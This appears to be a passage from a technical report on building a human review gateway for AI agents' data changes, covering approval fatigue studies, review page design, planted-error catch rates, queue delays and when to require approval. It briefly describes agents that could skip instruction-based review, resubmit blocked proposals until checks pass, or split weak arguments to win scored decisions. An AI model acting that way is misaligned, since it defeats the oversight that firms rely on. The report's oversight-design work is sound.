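The coding agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The first article describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely. The high acceptance rates alone don't prove that this happened, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Users rejected a much larger share, 39%, of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

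Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to permission requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the study to justify letting a software classifier approve most actions instead. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people who look after their own company's records may well do better.

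Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a much higher rate, from an online experiment with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average, but 12 of them let the assistant read private messages.

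A second group in Yan's experiment saw only ten requests because a model had already allowed the other eight actions. The group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so fewer requests didn't make people more careful. But the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which gave fatigue little time to build up.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that look like finished work, as wrong proposals usually do. They had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor test of their work.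 Time spent was a better sign. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

Records of real code reviews show a similar drift over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by each of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Better code from the agents may justify some of the change, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), however, described clicking through familiar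 requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Reviewers may therefore approve a long run of requests because they are tired or short of time, not only because they trust the agent.

None of these studies involved business records. Checking a number against a contract clause is easier than finding a flaw in a program, so reviewers of payment terms may catch far more than 39% of errors. They may also become careless faster, because the work is dull. A firm can find out only by measuring how many errors its own reviewers catch over time.

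### Choosing the reviewer

The gateway should send a proposal to someone who knows the data, even if a colleague is free sooner. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. These groups had only six and seven people, but the difference is in the direction one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For S-114, the owner of the supplier data is a better reviewer than a colleague who uses agents every day but has never read a supply contract.

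Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' work, and having a second person check a sample after a long run of approvals. Rotation helps only if the firm has several people who know the data. If only one person understands supplier contracts, the second check is more useful than rotating in someone from another department.

### Showing the change beside its source

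*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval request gave them too little information, showing a command such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code in the file. A page that showed the reviewer only a tool call for S-114 would have the same problem. She needs to see the effect in words: "The firm will pay S-114 after 45 days instead of 30."

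The old and new values should appear next to the payment clause, with enough of the contract around it to show which supplier and which invoices it covers. What else belongs on the page is less obvious. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to judge answers from an agent that searches the web, and tried three ways of summarising its work:

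| Display | Wrong answers that people recognised |
| --- | --- |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% |
| List of requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% |

Each display came with different questions, so the percentages can't be compared fairly. People's explanations of their mistakes are more helpful. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable, or that they could see evidence, although it didn't settle the question. The researchers then built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than before.

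For S-114, the list might have three requirements: the amendment is for this supplier, both parties have signed it, and no later amendment exists. It might also have one assumption, that the 45 days apply to invoices already in the system. The amendment may not mention those invoices, and a reviewer who saw only the number could easily miss the omission.

The agent's explanation should come last, because a fluent explanation can make weak evidence look stronger. Anthropic found something similar with an automatic classifier. It did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results, so the company removed both from its input.

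The page also has to show what the agent left out. In an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent avoided manipulative web designs more often, but their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen. A reviewer who sees only the document the agent cited has the same narrow view. Her page should therefore include the dated list of S-114's documents that the gateway uses to help check reads.

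### Making the reviewer decide first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a stronger remedy in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. With these designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, people relied less on wrong advice than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

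A gateway can apply the idea to payment terms by hiding the agent's proposed value until the reviewer has read the clause and typed the number of days she finds there. If she types 40 and the agent proposed 45, one of them has misread the contract. Nobody has tested this on data proposals. It would be tedious for a corrected phone number, so it makes most sense for fields where a wrong value costs money, such as payment terms and bank details.

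### Edits, reasons and a third answer

A reviewer who can only accept or reject a proposal has to send it back over a small mistake, and on a busy day she may accept it with the mistake. Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) present AgentClick, a browser page for reviewing the work of agents that otherwise run in a text terminal. The user can rewrite one paragraph of a draft email, remove a step from a plan, or approve only some parts of a code change. If she gives a reason for an edit, AgentClick saves it in a file that the agent reads in later sessions.

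Zhuang and colleagues demonstrate AgentClick in three walkthroughs but don't compare how well people review with and without it. AgentClick connects to the agent through written instructions, so an agent that ignored them could skip the review. A gateway that turns every write into a proposal prevents this.

The reviewer also needs a third answer besides yes and no. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants answer "insufficient information to confirm", and decided during the study that this was a valid answer for several questions. In the gateway, a third button could return the proposal to the buyer with a question, such as whether the new terms cover existing invoices.

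The gateway should require a reason for every rejection and edit, since the agent and the buyer can learn from it. If it also required a reason for every approval, reviewers would soon just type "ok". For approvals of an important field, it works better to ask the reviewer for a fact that appears only in the source, such as the date the new terms begin. The answer shows that someone opened the amendment, and the gateway can compare that answer with the proposal.

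### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A firm can measure how well its reviewers work by planting proposals it knows are wrong and tracking the catch rate, which is the share that reviewers reject or correct. Anthropic's vendor used the same method when it swapped the text of a permission request for a dangerous command, and approving the request never ran that command. The gateway needs an equivalent safeguard, so it marks each planted proposal in a field reviewers can't see, and the program that commits changes rejects any proposal with that mark.

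The planted errors should resemble real ones. For payment terms, the firm could plant a 450 where the contract gives 45, another supplier's amendment, or a clause that a later amendment has replaced. If every planted error is an absurd number, the catch rate will look good while reviewers still miss replaced clauses. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so the firm should also count how often reviewers reject proposals known to be correct.

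The value of an approval depends on the share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose agents file 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors and approve everything else, 12 or 13 wrong changes reach the official data, or 1.3% of those approved. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 43 get through, or 4.3%. Committing every proposal unread would give an error rate of 5%, so the firm would be paying for review that hardly improved its data.

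If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. If they catch 75 of 100, the range narrows to between 66% and 82%. Combining a whole team's results over several months is therefore better than ranking individuals on five proposals each.

Planted errors may also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group contained six people, so the evidence is weak at best. If the effect is real, a few planted errors each week would work better than a yearly batch. The firm should tell reviewers that it plants errors and show them the result right after each decision.

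### When the evidence conflicts

One clause settles S-114's terms. Other decisions depend on several sources that disagree, and a reviewer who can only accept or reject the final value leaves no trace of which source she found wrong. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose a design they call contestable governance. Specialist agents file arguments for and against each possible value, with sources. A steward, the person responsible for the data, can accept, reject, modify or add arguments before the commit. The design has seven requirements:

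1. Each proposal cites the fields and documents it relies on.
2. A reviewer can contest it before the commit.
3. Each decision can be traced to the agent, the model version and a named reviewer.
4. People and programs can add to the history but not alter it.
5. A single query retrieves the full path from the sources to the decision.
6. A decision has to pass a further check before agents may use it as a precedent.
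7. The system stores the reviewer's interventions as data that the firm can measure.

Their main example is a warranty claim for an air handler, a machine that moves air through a building's ducts. The firm has to record why the unit failed. The candidates are a drifting temperature sensor and a broken linkage on the damper, the flap that controls the airflow. The agents file eight arguments, and the steward later adds a ninth:

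| Candidate | Argument | Source | Base score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | for: the fault code concerns air temperature | claim record | 0.70 |
| Sensor | for: someone replaced the sensor | claim record | 0.65 |
| Sensor | for: the title mentions sensor drift | service bulletin | 0.80 |
| Sensor | against: the damper doesn't move on command | measurements from the unit | 0.75 |
| Sensor | against: the bulletin covers other serial numbers | bulletin and claim record | 0.75 |
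| Linkage | for: the damper doesn't move on command | measurements from the unit | 0.80 |
| Linkage | for: the linkage was loose | technician's note | 0.85 |
| Linkage | against: the fault code points to a sensor | claim record | 0.70 |
| Sensor | against, added by the steward: the new sensor didn't clear the fault | technician's note | 0.85 |

A formula turns the base scores into strengths. Within one candidate, arguments on the same side support each other and attack those on the other side:

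```
u = base score + 0.3 × (sum of supporters' strengths)
               − 0.3 × (sum of attackers' strengths)
strength = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))
```

The first round uses the base scores as strengths. For the fault code as an argument for the sensor, u is 0.70 + 0.3 × (0.65 + 0.80) − 0.3 × (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.685, which gives a strength of 0.665. The software repeats the calculation with the new strengths, and after ten rounds this strength has settled at 0.683. A candidate's margin is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total against it. For the sensor, that is 0.683 + 0.673 + 0.703 − 0.576 − 0.576 = 0.907. The linkage has a margin of 0.839, so without a reviewer the system would record the sensor, which is the wrong cause.

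The steward sees that the bulletin covers serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, while this unit's number ends in 2407. She rejects the argument that relied on the bulletin's title and adds the technician's finding that the new sensor didn't help. The sensor's margin falls to −1.016. The linkage now wins, with its margin still at 0.839 because none of its arguments has changed. Rejecting the bulletin argument alone would have changed the outcome, since it would have lowered the sensor's margin to about −0.04.

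Akhtar and Freeman invented the unit and its records for this example, and chose the base scores to create a contested decision. They didn't measure whether reviewers decide more accurately with this design, or how much longer they take. Their published software runs the full process on one other invented case, a temperature sensor with an ambiguous name, while the warranty workflow remains a proposal.

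The scoring also gives more weight to the number of arguments than to their quality. An argument with no supporters or attackers ends up with a strength of 0.50 if its base score is zero, and only 0.73 if its base score is perfect. Two of the arguments for the sensor come from the same claim record, and an agent could win a close decision by splitting one weak reason into three. Rescaled scores can also mislead a reviewer into taking a near tie for near certainty. In the case of the ambiguous name, the software displayed the two leading candidates' margins of 0.045 and 0.044 as 1.00 and 0.99.

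A gateway can use the layout without the arithmetic. If S-114's amendment gives 45 days but a later letter gives 30, the page can list each reason on its own line with its source. The reviewer can then strike out the one that doesn't apply, which ties her rejection to a particular document.

### What the review record must hold

The review record adds to the proposal what happened between filing and decision. For proposal 2207, it could look like this, with invented values:

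| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewer | employee number of the supplier data owner |
| Content reviewed | hash of the proposal as she saw it |
| Page opened and decision made | 15:10 and 15:14 |
| Sources opened | amendment 2 |
| Answer typed before seeing the new value | 45 |
| Decision and edits | approved, no edits |
| Reason | "Both parties signed; no later amendment" |
| Agent's model and prompt | version of each |
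| Rule that chose the review path | version 4 |
| Later corrections | none so far |

The time the reviewer spent on the page is a better sign of whether she read the proposal than the time the proposal waited. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical delay between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell. The longer delay probably came from a longer queue. Two seconds on the page is too short for her to have read the clause, though even four minutes wouldn't prove that she had.

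Akhtar and Freeman's record also includes the arguments the steward rejected, her reason for each action, and the scores before and after review. An auditor can recompute the outcome from the stored arguments without rerunning a model. This confirms that the outcome follows from them, though the arguments may still be wrong. The published software doesn't yet keep the full history because a second edit to an argument overwrites the first.

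Stored decisions can also spread mistakes, because if agents look up past approvals as precedents, one careless approval can shape many later proposals. Akhtar and Freeman would admit only verified decisions to the library that agents search. A reviewer could later remove one, and the system would then flag every decision that relied on it. AgentClick's memory file has no comparable check on whether a user's reason was sound. The lack of one may be fine for the tone of an email, but someone should check a rule such as "this supplier always gets 45 days" before agents reuse it.

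### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act address similar issues, but they apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and judging a person's creditworthiness, and AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch or generally require a person to approve each change, but an approval button under an unexplained command would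 be weak evidence of effective oversight.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A firm has to classify each AI system by its intended use, even when two systems use the same gateway. An agent that proposes new payment terms for a corporate supplier would normally fall outside the high-risk group, but one that evaluates employees for promotion may well fall inside it.

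## What waiting for approval costs

Careful review protects the firm from wrong proposals, but it also delays correct ones, because a reviewer may spend several minutes on one proposal while the others wait.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer can decide 20 proposals an hour, or one every three minutes on average. As long as agents file fewer than that, a simple formula from queueing theory gives the mean time from filing to decision, in hours:

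```
mean time to a decision = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)
```

If 16 requests arrive an hour and a reviewer can handle 20, the average time from request to decision is 1 / (20 − 16) of an hour, or 15 minutes. The review takes three of those minutes, and the other 12 are waiting.

| Proposals filed per hour | Mean time to a decision | Proposals waiting or under review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | under 7 minutes | about 1 |
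| 16 | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 19 | 1 hour | 19 |
| 22 | keeps growing | 2 more every hour |

Going from 16 to 19 proposals an hour adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's work but quadruples the delay, because she then has almost no spare time to catch up after a difficult contract or a sudden rush. At 22 an hour, the backlog grows for as long as agents file at that rate. If the firm sends half of those 22 elsewhere, the remaining 11 take under seven minutes each on average.

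The formula assumes that proposals arrive independently and at random, and that one reviewer takes them in order without a break. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that the queue has had time to settle. More regular work shortens the wait. If every review took exactly three minutes, the mean wait at 19 proposals an hour would be about half an hour. But agents often file proposals in bursts. If an agent works through a list and files 60 in a minute, the last one waits three hours, even if the reviewer was idle beforehand.

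Under these assumptions, one proposal in 20 takes more than three times the mean time, which is over three hours at 19 arrivals an hour. Capacity also depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. She spent four minutes on proposal 2207. At that pace she could decide only 15 proposals an hour, so even 16 arrivals an hour would be too many.

Nights and weekends add delay that the formula leaves out. A proposal filed on Friday at 18:00 waits 63 hours for review to resume on Monday at 9:00, and by then the proposals filed over the weekend are in the queue too. A reviewer who spends 40 hours a week on proposals can decide 800, but agents that file only five an hour around the clock produce 840 a week. A firm should therefore compare the number of proposals filed each week with the number its reviewers can decide before it works out the delay during office hours.

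### Approval before publication on Wikipedia

Several language editions of Wikipedia have long used FlaggedRevs, software that hides edits by anonymous and new contributors from the public until a trusted volunteer approves them. Readers see the last approved version, much as the gateway returns 30 days while the change to 45 is pending. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) compared 17 editions in the year before and the year after they introduced FlaggedRevs.

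The number of bad edits the public saw each month, counted as visible edits that were later reverted, fell by 1.27 standard deviations, a large drop compared with the usual variation between months. The share of submitted edits that were reverted didn't clearly change, so the prospect of review doesn't seem to have made people submit better work. Edits by people without accounts seem to have declined at first, and newcomers became slightly less likely to return. The study could reliably detect only fairly large effects on an edition's activity, so it may have missed smaller losses.

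On German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 people with review rights, the median delay for edits by people without accounts was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about an eighth as many reviewers (2,422), and its median delay was over 150 times as long, at more than 13 days. Tran and colleagues don't report how many edits each group had to handle, but the gap could be this large if edits on Russian Wikipedia arrived almost as fast as reviewers could check them. The rules also differ. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), each edition can choose whose edits wait and when the software exempts a contributor.

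Of the study's results, the drop in visible errors applies best to company data, because a gateway also holds back unapproved changes. However, the study counted only errors that someone later reverted, so it missed any bad edits that reviewers approved and nobody noticed.

The findings on participation apply more to the buyer than to her agent, which won't lose interest after a slow decision. FlaggedRevs also didn't tell contributors whether a reviewer had accepted their edit, so they had little to learn from. A gateway that returns the reviewer's reasons may give its users more to learn from. The biggest difference is how much harm a delay can do. A correction to an encyclopedia article can often wait two weeks, but an update to a supplier's bank details may not be able to.

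### Outside approval of software changes

DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, has studied approval by people outside the team that makes a change. In the survey behind DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations required a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery. The researchers found no evidence that such approval reduced the share of changes that failed. They did find support for the idea that slow approval could do harm by leading teams to release larger batches less often, so that more can go wrong at once.

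These are correlations in survey answers. An organisation may set up a board because its software often fails, and DORA notes that organisations commonly respond to failures by adding approvals. So the figure of 2.6 doesn't show how much a firm would gain by abolishing its board. The finding on failures is also weaker evidence for data, because faulty software often causes a visible outage, while wrong payment terms can go unnoticed for months.

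DORA still wants a second person to approve each change, but recommends a colleague on the same team, supported by automatic tests. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book from the same line of research, extends this advice to database changes, though this probably refers more to changes in a database's structure than to changes in single values. For S-114, the equivalent colleague is the supplier data owner, who knows the contracts. A committee of managers that met every Thursday would add an average wait of three and a half days before each review. It might also reject few changes. DZone's *Change Control Doesn't Work* quotes a finding by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that change boards at financial firms approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed.

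DORA found that respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. This suggests an easy improvement, since the gateway can tell the buyer who will review her proposal and when to expect an answer.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, which the company reached after ten months. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

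| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this figure then fell. For pull requests that received a written comment from a person, it peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume. The overall figure is misleading on its own because it fell as a result of more work bypassing careful review.

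The share of changes that developers had to reverse didn't rise, and bug fixes didn't become disproportionately common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss defects that nobody has found yet. The study also covered only one company, which had generous AI budgets.

Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI developers' repositories, another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, but less than 30% of those from people who run fleets of agents. Only about 50% of that group's pull requests were reviewed by another person in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents explain at most part of the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written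 by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

A gateway can prevent the bypass because only its commit account can write to the supplier table. The extra work must then lead to either a longer queue or faster approvals. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A company whose agents suddenly file twice as many proposals through a gateway should expect the same.

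The firm can look for this by reporting time in the queue and time on the review page separately for each type of field. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also recommends tracking the share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes that need manual approval.

### The less visible costs

While a proposal waits, other agents act on the old value. For S-114, the firm may pay an invoice 15 days earlier than it has to, which costs little. An outdated price can cost much more, as with the pricing agent that quoted $49.99 after the price had risen to $59.99. Suppose that price change is proposed on Friday evening and the shop sells 40 units an hour. Waiting 63 hours for approval on Monday morning costs 63 × 40 × $10, or $25,200.

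The longer a proposal waits, the more likely it also is to go stale because someone has changed the same record. A strict gateway makes the agent refile a stale proposal, which adds to the queue that caused the delay. If agents file 19 new proposals an hour and 5% of all decisions lead to a refiling, the reviewer receives 20 an hour (19 / 0.95). That is her full capacity, so the one-hour average no longer holds and the delay keeps growing.

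People who can't wait look for a way around the gateway. A buyer may phone a clerk who can edit the supplier record by hand, and the change becomes official without a link to the amendment. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough for emergencies too. If urgent changes regularly bypass the gateway, the firm should treat this as a sign that its queue is too long, not only as misconduct.

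A reviewer under pressure can also shorten the queue by checking less. If 22 proposals arrive an hour and she spends two and a half minutes on each instead of three, her capacity rises from 20 to 24 an hour, the backlog stops growing, and the mean time to a decision settles at 30 minutes. The improved delay figures don't show which documents she has stopped opening.

The firm therefore has to consider delay and catch rate together. If 5% of proposals are wrong, and the reviewer spends three minutes on each proposal and catches 75% of the errors, she spends 80 minutes for every error she catches. If hurrying lowered her catch rate to 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, each caught error would take about six hours, even though she works faster.

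### Ways to shorten the queue

Grouping proposals saves review time when several are based on the same document. Suppose ten of the 22 proposals filed in an hour come from one framework agreement. Reviewing all 22 separately takes 66 minutes, or three minutes each. If the reviewer instead reads the agreement once, in three minutes, and then spends one minute on each of the ten, the total falls to 49 minutes.

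A reviewer who receives a group of proposals may check the first two rows and approve the rest. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, analysed 1,110 comments from Google engineers and found that AI often moves work from the author of a change to its reviewer, who still has to check every line. They recommend small batches. A gateway should therefore group proposals only if they share a source, limit the size of each group, and let the reviewer reject one row without holding up the others. It should also group only proposals that are already waiting, because holding them until a group is full adds to the delay.

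Adding a second reviewer is simpler but costs a salary. With two equally fast reviewers and 22 proposals an hour, the mean wait for approval is 6.7 minutes if each reviewer handles a separate half of the proposals. It falls to 4.3 minutes if they share one queue, because neither is idle while the other has a backlog. The firm has to accept that reviewing fills only 55% of their time if it wants to keep the wait this short. Both reviewers also have to know the data, or more errors will get through. Changing when people work can also help. If someone reviews on Saturday at 9:00, Friday evening's proposal waits 15 hours instead of 63.

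Automatic checks can return a faulty proposal before anyone reviews it. If they send back four of the 22 proposals an hour, the reviewer gets 18 and the mean wait for approval is 30 minutes. But someone has to write and maintain the rules, and a rule that limits payment terms to 60 days will block a genuine 90-day contract unless there is a way to appeal. An agent may also resubmit the same four proposals with small changes until they pass, so the gateway should limit repeated attempts.

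A language model can check things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether the clause gives 45 days and covers existing invoices. Baolin and Harvey would give such feedback to the author rather than to the reviewer. In the gateway, the purchasing agent would get the objection while its proposal is still a draft.

A checking model's mistakes are harder to predict than a rule's. A forged amendment may fool both the agent and the model that checks its work. A reviewer who reads "no problems found" may also look no further. It is safer to let the model send drafts back or raise objections, but not approve anything, and to hide a favourable verdict until the reviewer has decided. The model can also move urgent proposals to the front of the queue, though the others then wait longer.

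### Answers from unmerged branches

Sometimes people need an answer before the review is finished. The branch that gives 6,000 suppliers 45-day terms may still be unapproved when a finance manager has to plan for January. Sheng and colleagues suggest letting people query several branches at once to get a partial answer sooner.

Tagliabue (2026), in *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once*, demonstrates such a system. In his example, three agents forecast an online shop's sales on separate branches and get different results. The system runs each question on every branch. For a number, it shows one result per branch and a short summary. For a yes-or-no question, it answers "true" or "false" if all branches agree and "mixed" if they don't. For a list, it shows which entries the branches share and where they differ. Applied to the supplier branch, the method would give these answers:

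| Question about January | Main | Branch with new terms | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much is due? | €31 million | €17 million | both figures, labelled |
| Is more than €10 million due? | yes | yes | true |
| Is more than €20 million due? | yes | no | mixed |

If the manager only needs to know whether to keep €10 million available, he doesn't have to wait for the review, because the answer is the same on every branch. This idea comes from supervaluationism, a philosophical approach to vague language in which a statement is true if it holds under every acceptable way of making it precise. Here each branch is one of those ways. The system evaluates the whole statement on each branch, so it never accepts "more than €20 million is due, and it isn't", even though each half is true on one of the branches.

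Running everything on every branch could be slow, so Tagliabue changed the query engine to reuse work. With 50 branches, a query that combined a shared table with branch-specific data ran 12 times as fast as separate queries, but a simple count ran only half as fast as separate queries. A yes-or-no question took about 11 milliseconds regardless of the number of branches, because the engine can stop as soon as it finds two branches with different answers. Tagliabue, who works at Bauplan, tested speed, not whether such answers help people make better decisions.

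The method works for competing forecasts, where the firm will choose only one, but it can mislead when the firm may merge several branches. Suppose a second branch cancels some orders and lowers the amount due in January from €31 million to €24 million. "At least €15 million is due" is true on main and on both branches. But if the firm merges both and the reductions don't overlap, only €10 million will be due. When changes can add up, the gateway also has to test the statement against combinations of branches.

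An unreviewed branch may be wrong, and one bad forecast is enough to change an answer from "true" to "mixed". The gateway should include only branches that have passed the automatic checks and that the person asking is allowed to see, and it should name those branches in the answer. Answers that draw on unreviewed branches are suitable for planning, but an agent that pays invoices needs a single approved value, so it should read only from main.

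## Deciding which writes need approval first

A firm can also shorten the queue by sending fewer writes to it. For each kind of write, the gateway can do one of five things:

- forbid it, so that only a person working outside the agent can make the change;
- hold it as a proposal until a reviewer approves it (review before commit);
- commit it at once and have a person check it later, with a way to undo it (review after commit);
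- commit it at once and have a person check a random sample;
- commit it at once and only log it.

Throughout this report, changes to S-114's payment terms have required review before commit. Correcting a misspelled street name in the same record probably doesn't need review, and an agent should never be able to change the list of people who may approve supplier data.

### Review by default, or speed

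One reason to review every write that no rule exempts is that forgetting to exempt a harmless write only makes a few people wait, whereas a firm that forgets to require review for a dangerous one may not find out until it has lost money.

Other software is unlikely to catch what the gateway lets through. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of MCP servers in the official registry and of 41 open-source applications and toolkits that connect agents to such servers. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. By default, 32 of the 41 programs don't ask the user to confirm either. Some server authors expect the application to ask, and toolkits leave it to whoever builds the application. The study doesn't measure how many calls run without approval, and operators can switch approval on.

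The gateway also can't distinguish good requests from bad ones by their form. The software vendor WSO2 (2026) points out that a call an agent makes because of hostile text looks the same as one the user wanted.

The argument for letting some writes proceed without prior approval is that reviewers have limited attention. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that a reviewer who rechecks reliable work has less time for fragile work, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that frequent requests can make reviews worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI in software security, claims that approving each action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of actions that stay within set limits. It bases this claim on Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency, which didn't compare the two methods, so a firm should test it on its own data.

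Both sides can be right. A firm can require approval by default, which covers writes that nobody has thought about yet, and then exempt a write for the sake of speed once the firm knows enough about it.

### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of undoing

Let p be the chance that a write is wrong, and c the share of wrong writes that a reviewer catches. Let w be the cost of the delay if the write has to wait. Let u be the cost of a caught error if the write has already taken effect, which is the harm done before the undo plus the cost of undoing it. Two more costs arise either way: the reviewer's time (r) and the harm from an error that nobody catches (L). The expected cost of one write is then:

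```
review before commit = r + w         + p × (1 − c) × L
review after commit  = r + p × c × u + p × (1 − c) × L
```

The two lines differ only in the middle, so review before commit is cheaper when w is smaller than p × c × u.

Suppose an agent copies contact details from suppliers' emails, and typing errors make 2% of its writes wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors, and waiting for approval costs $2 per write. An error that gets through costs $50, because a notice goes astray and a clerk has to resend it. Requiring approval therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $50, or $0.70, per write. That is less than the cost of waiting, so the gateway should commit the change and let someone check it afterwards.

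The same agent also updates suppliers' bank accounts. If it records the wrong account, the next payment goes to a stranger, and the firm loses $40,000 before anyone corrects the record. The threshold is now $560, so the change should wait for approval.

These figures also support holding a write for review when a firm isn't sure which kind it is. Holding changes to contact details wastes $1.30 per write ($2 − $0.70), while committing changes to bank accounts without review loses $558 per write ($560 − $2).

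The formula assumes that reviewers catch as many errors after the commit as before it. They may catch fewer, because nobody is waiting for the answer and the change looks settled. If the catch rate after commit is 50%, and an uncaught error in contact details eventually costs $500, the threshold becomes 0.02 × (0.5 × $50 + 0.2 × $500), or $2.50. Review before commit is then the better choice for contact details too. But reviewers sometimes have better evidence after the commit, for example when an email to the new address has bounced.

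A similar comparison shows when to check only a sample. Reviewing every write after commit pays for itself if r is less than p × c × (L − u), the average harm that an undo prevents. If an agent tags products by category, a wrong tag might cost $60 if it stays and $10 if someone fixes it. Checking a tag saves $0.70 on average but takes three minutes of a reviewer's time, which costs $2 at $40 an hour. The firm should therefore check only enough tags to notice a rise in the error rate.

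### What is hard to estimate

The firm can't directly observe p, the share of proposals that are wrong, because reviewers miss some errors. It can measure p × c, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or correct because they are wrong. If that share is 14 in 1,000 and reviewers catch 70% of planted errors (c = 0.7), then p is about 0.014 / 0.7, or 2%.

An attacker can change p. If attackers learn that the gateway commits changes to some field without review, they will target that field with forged requests, and last year's error rate will no longer predict p.

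The average for u can depend on a few very expensive cases. Most wrong bank accounts may take only a phone call to fix because the bank returns the payment, while one in fifty costs $2 million. The average is then about $40,000, but a firm that has seen only ten such errors would probably guess far less.

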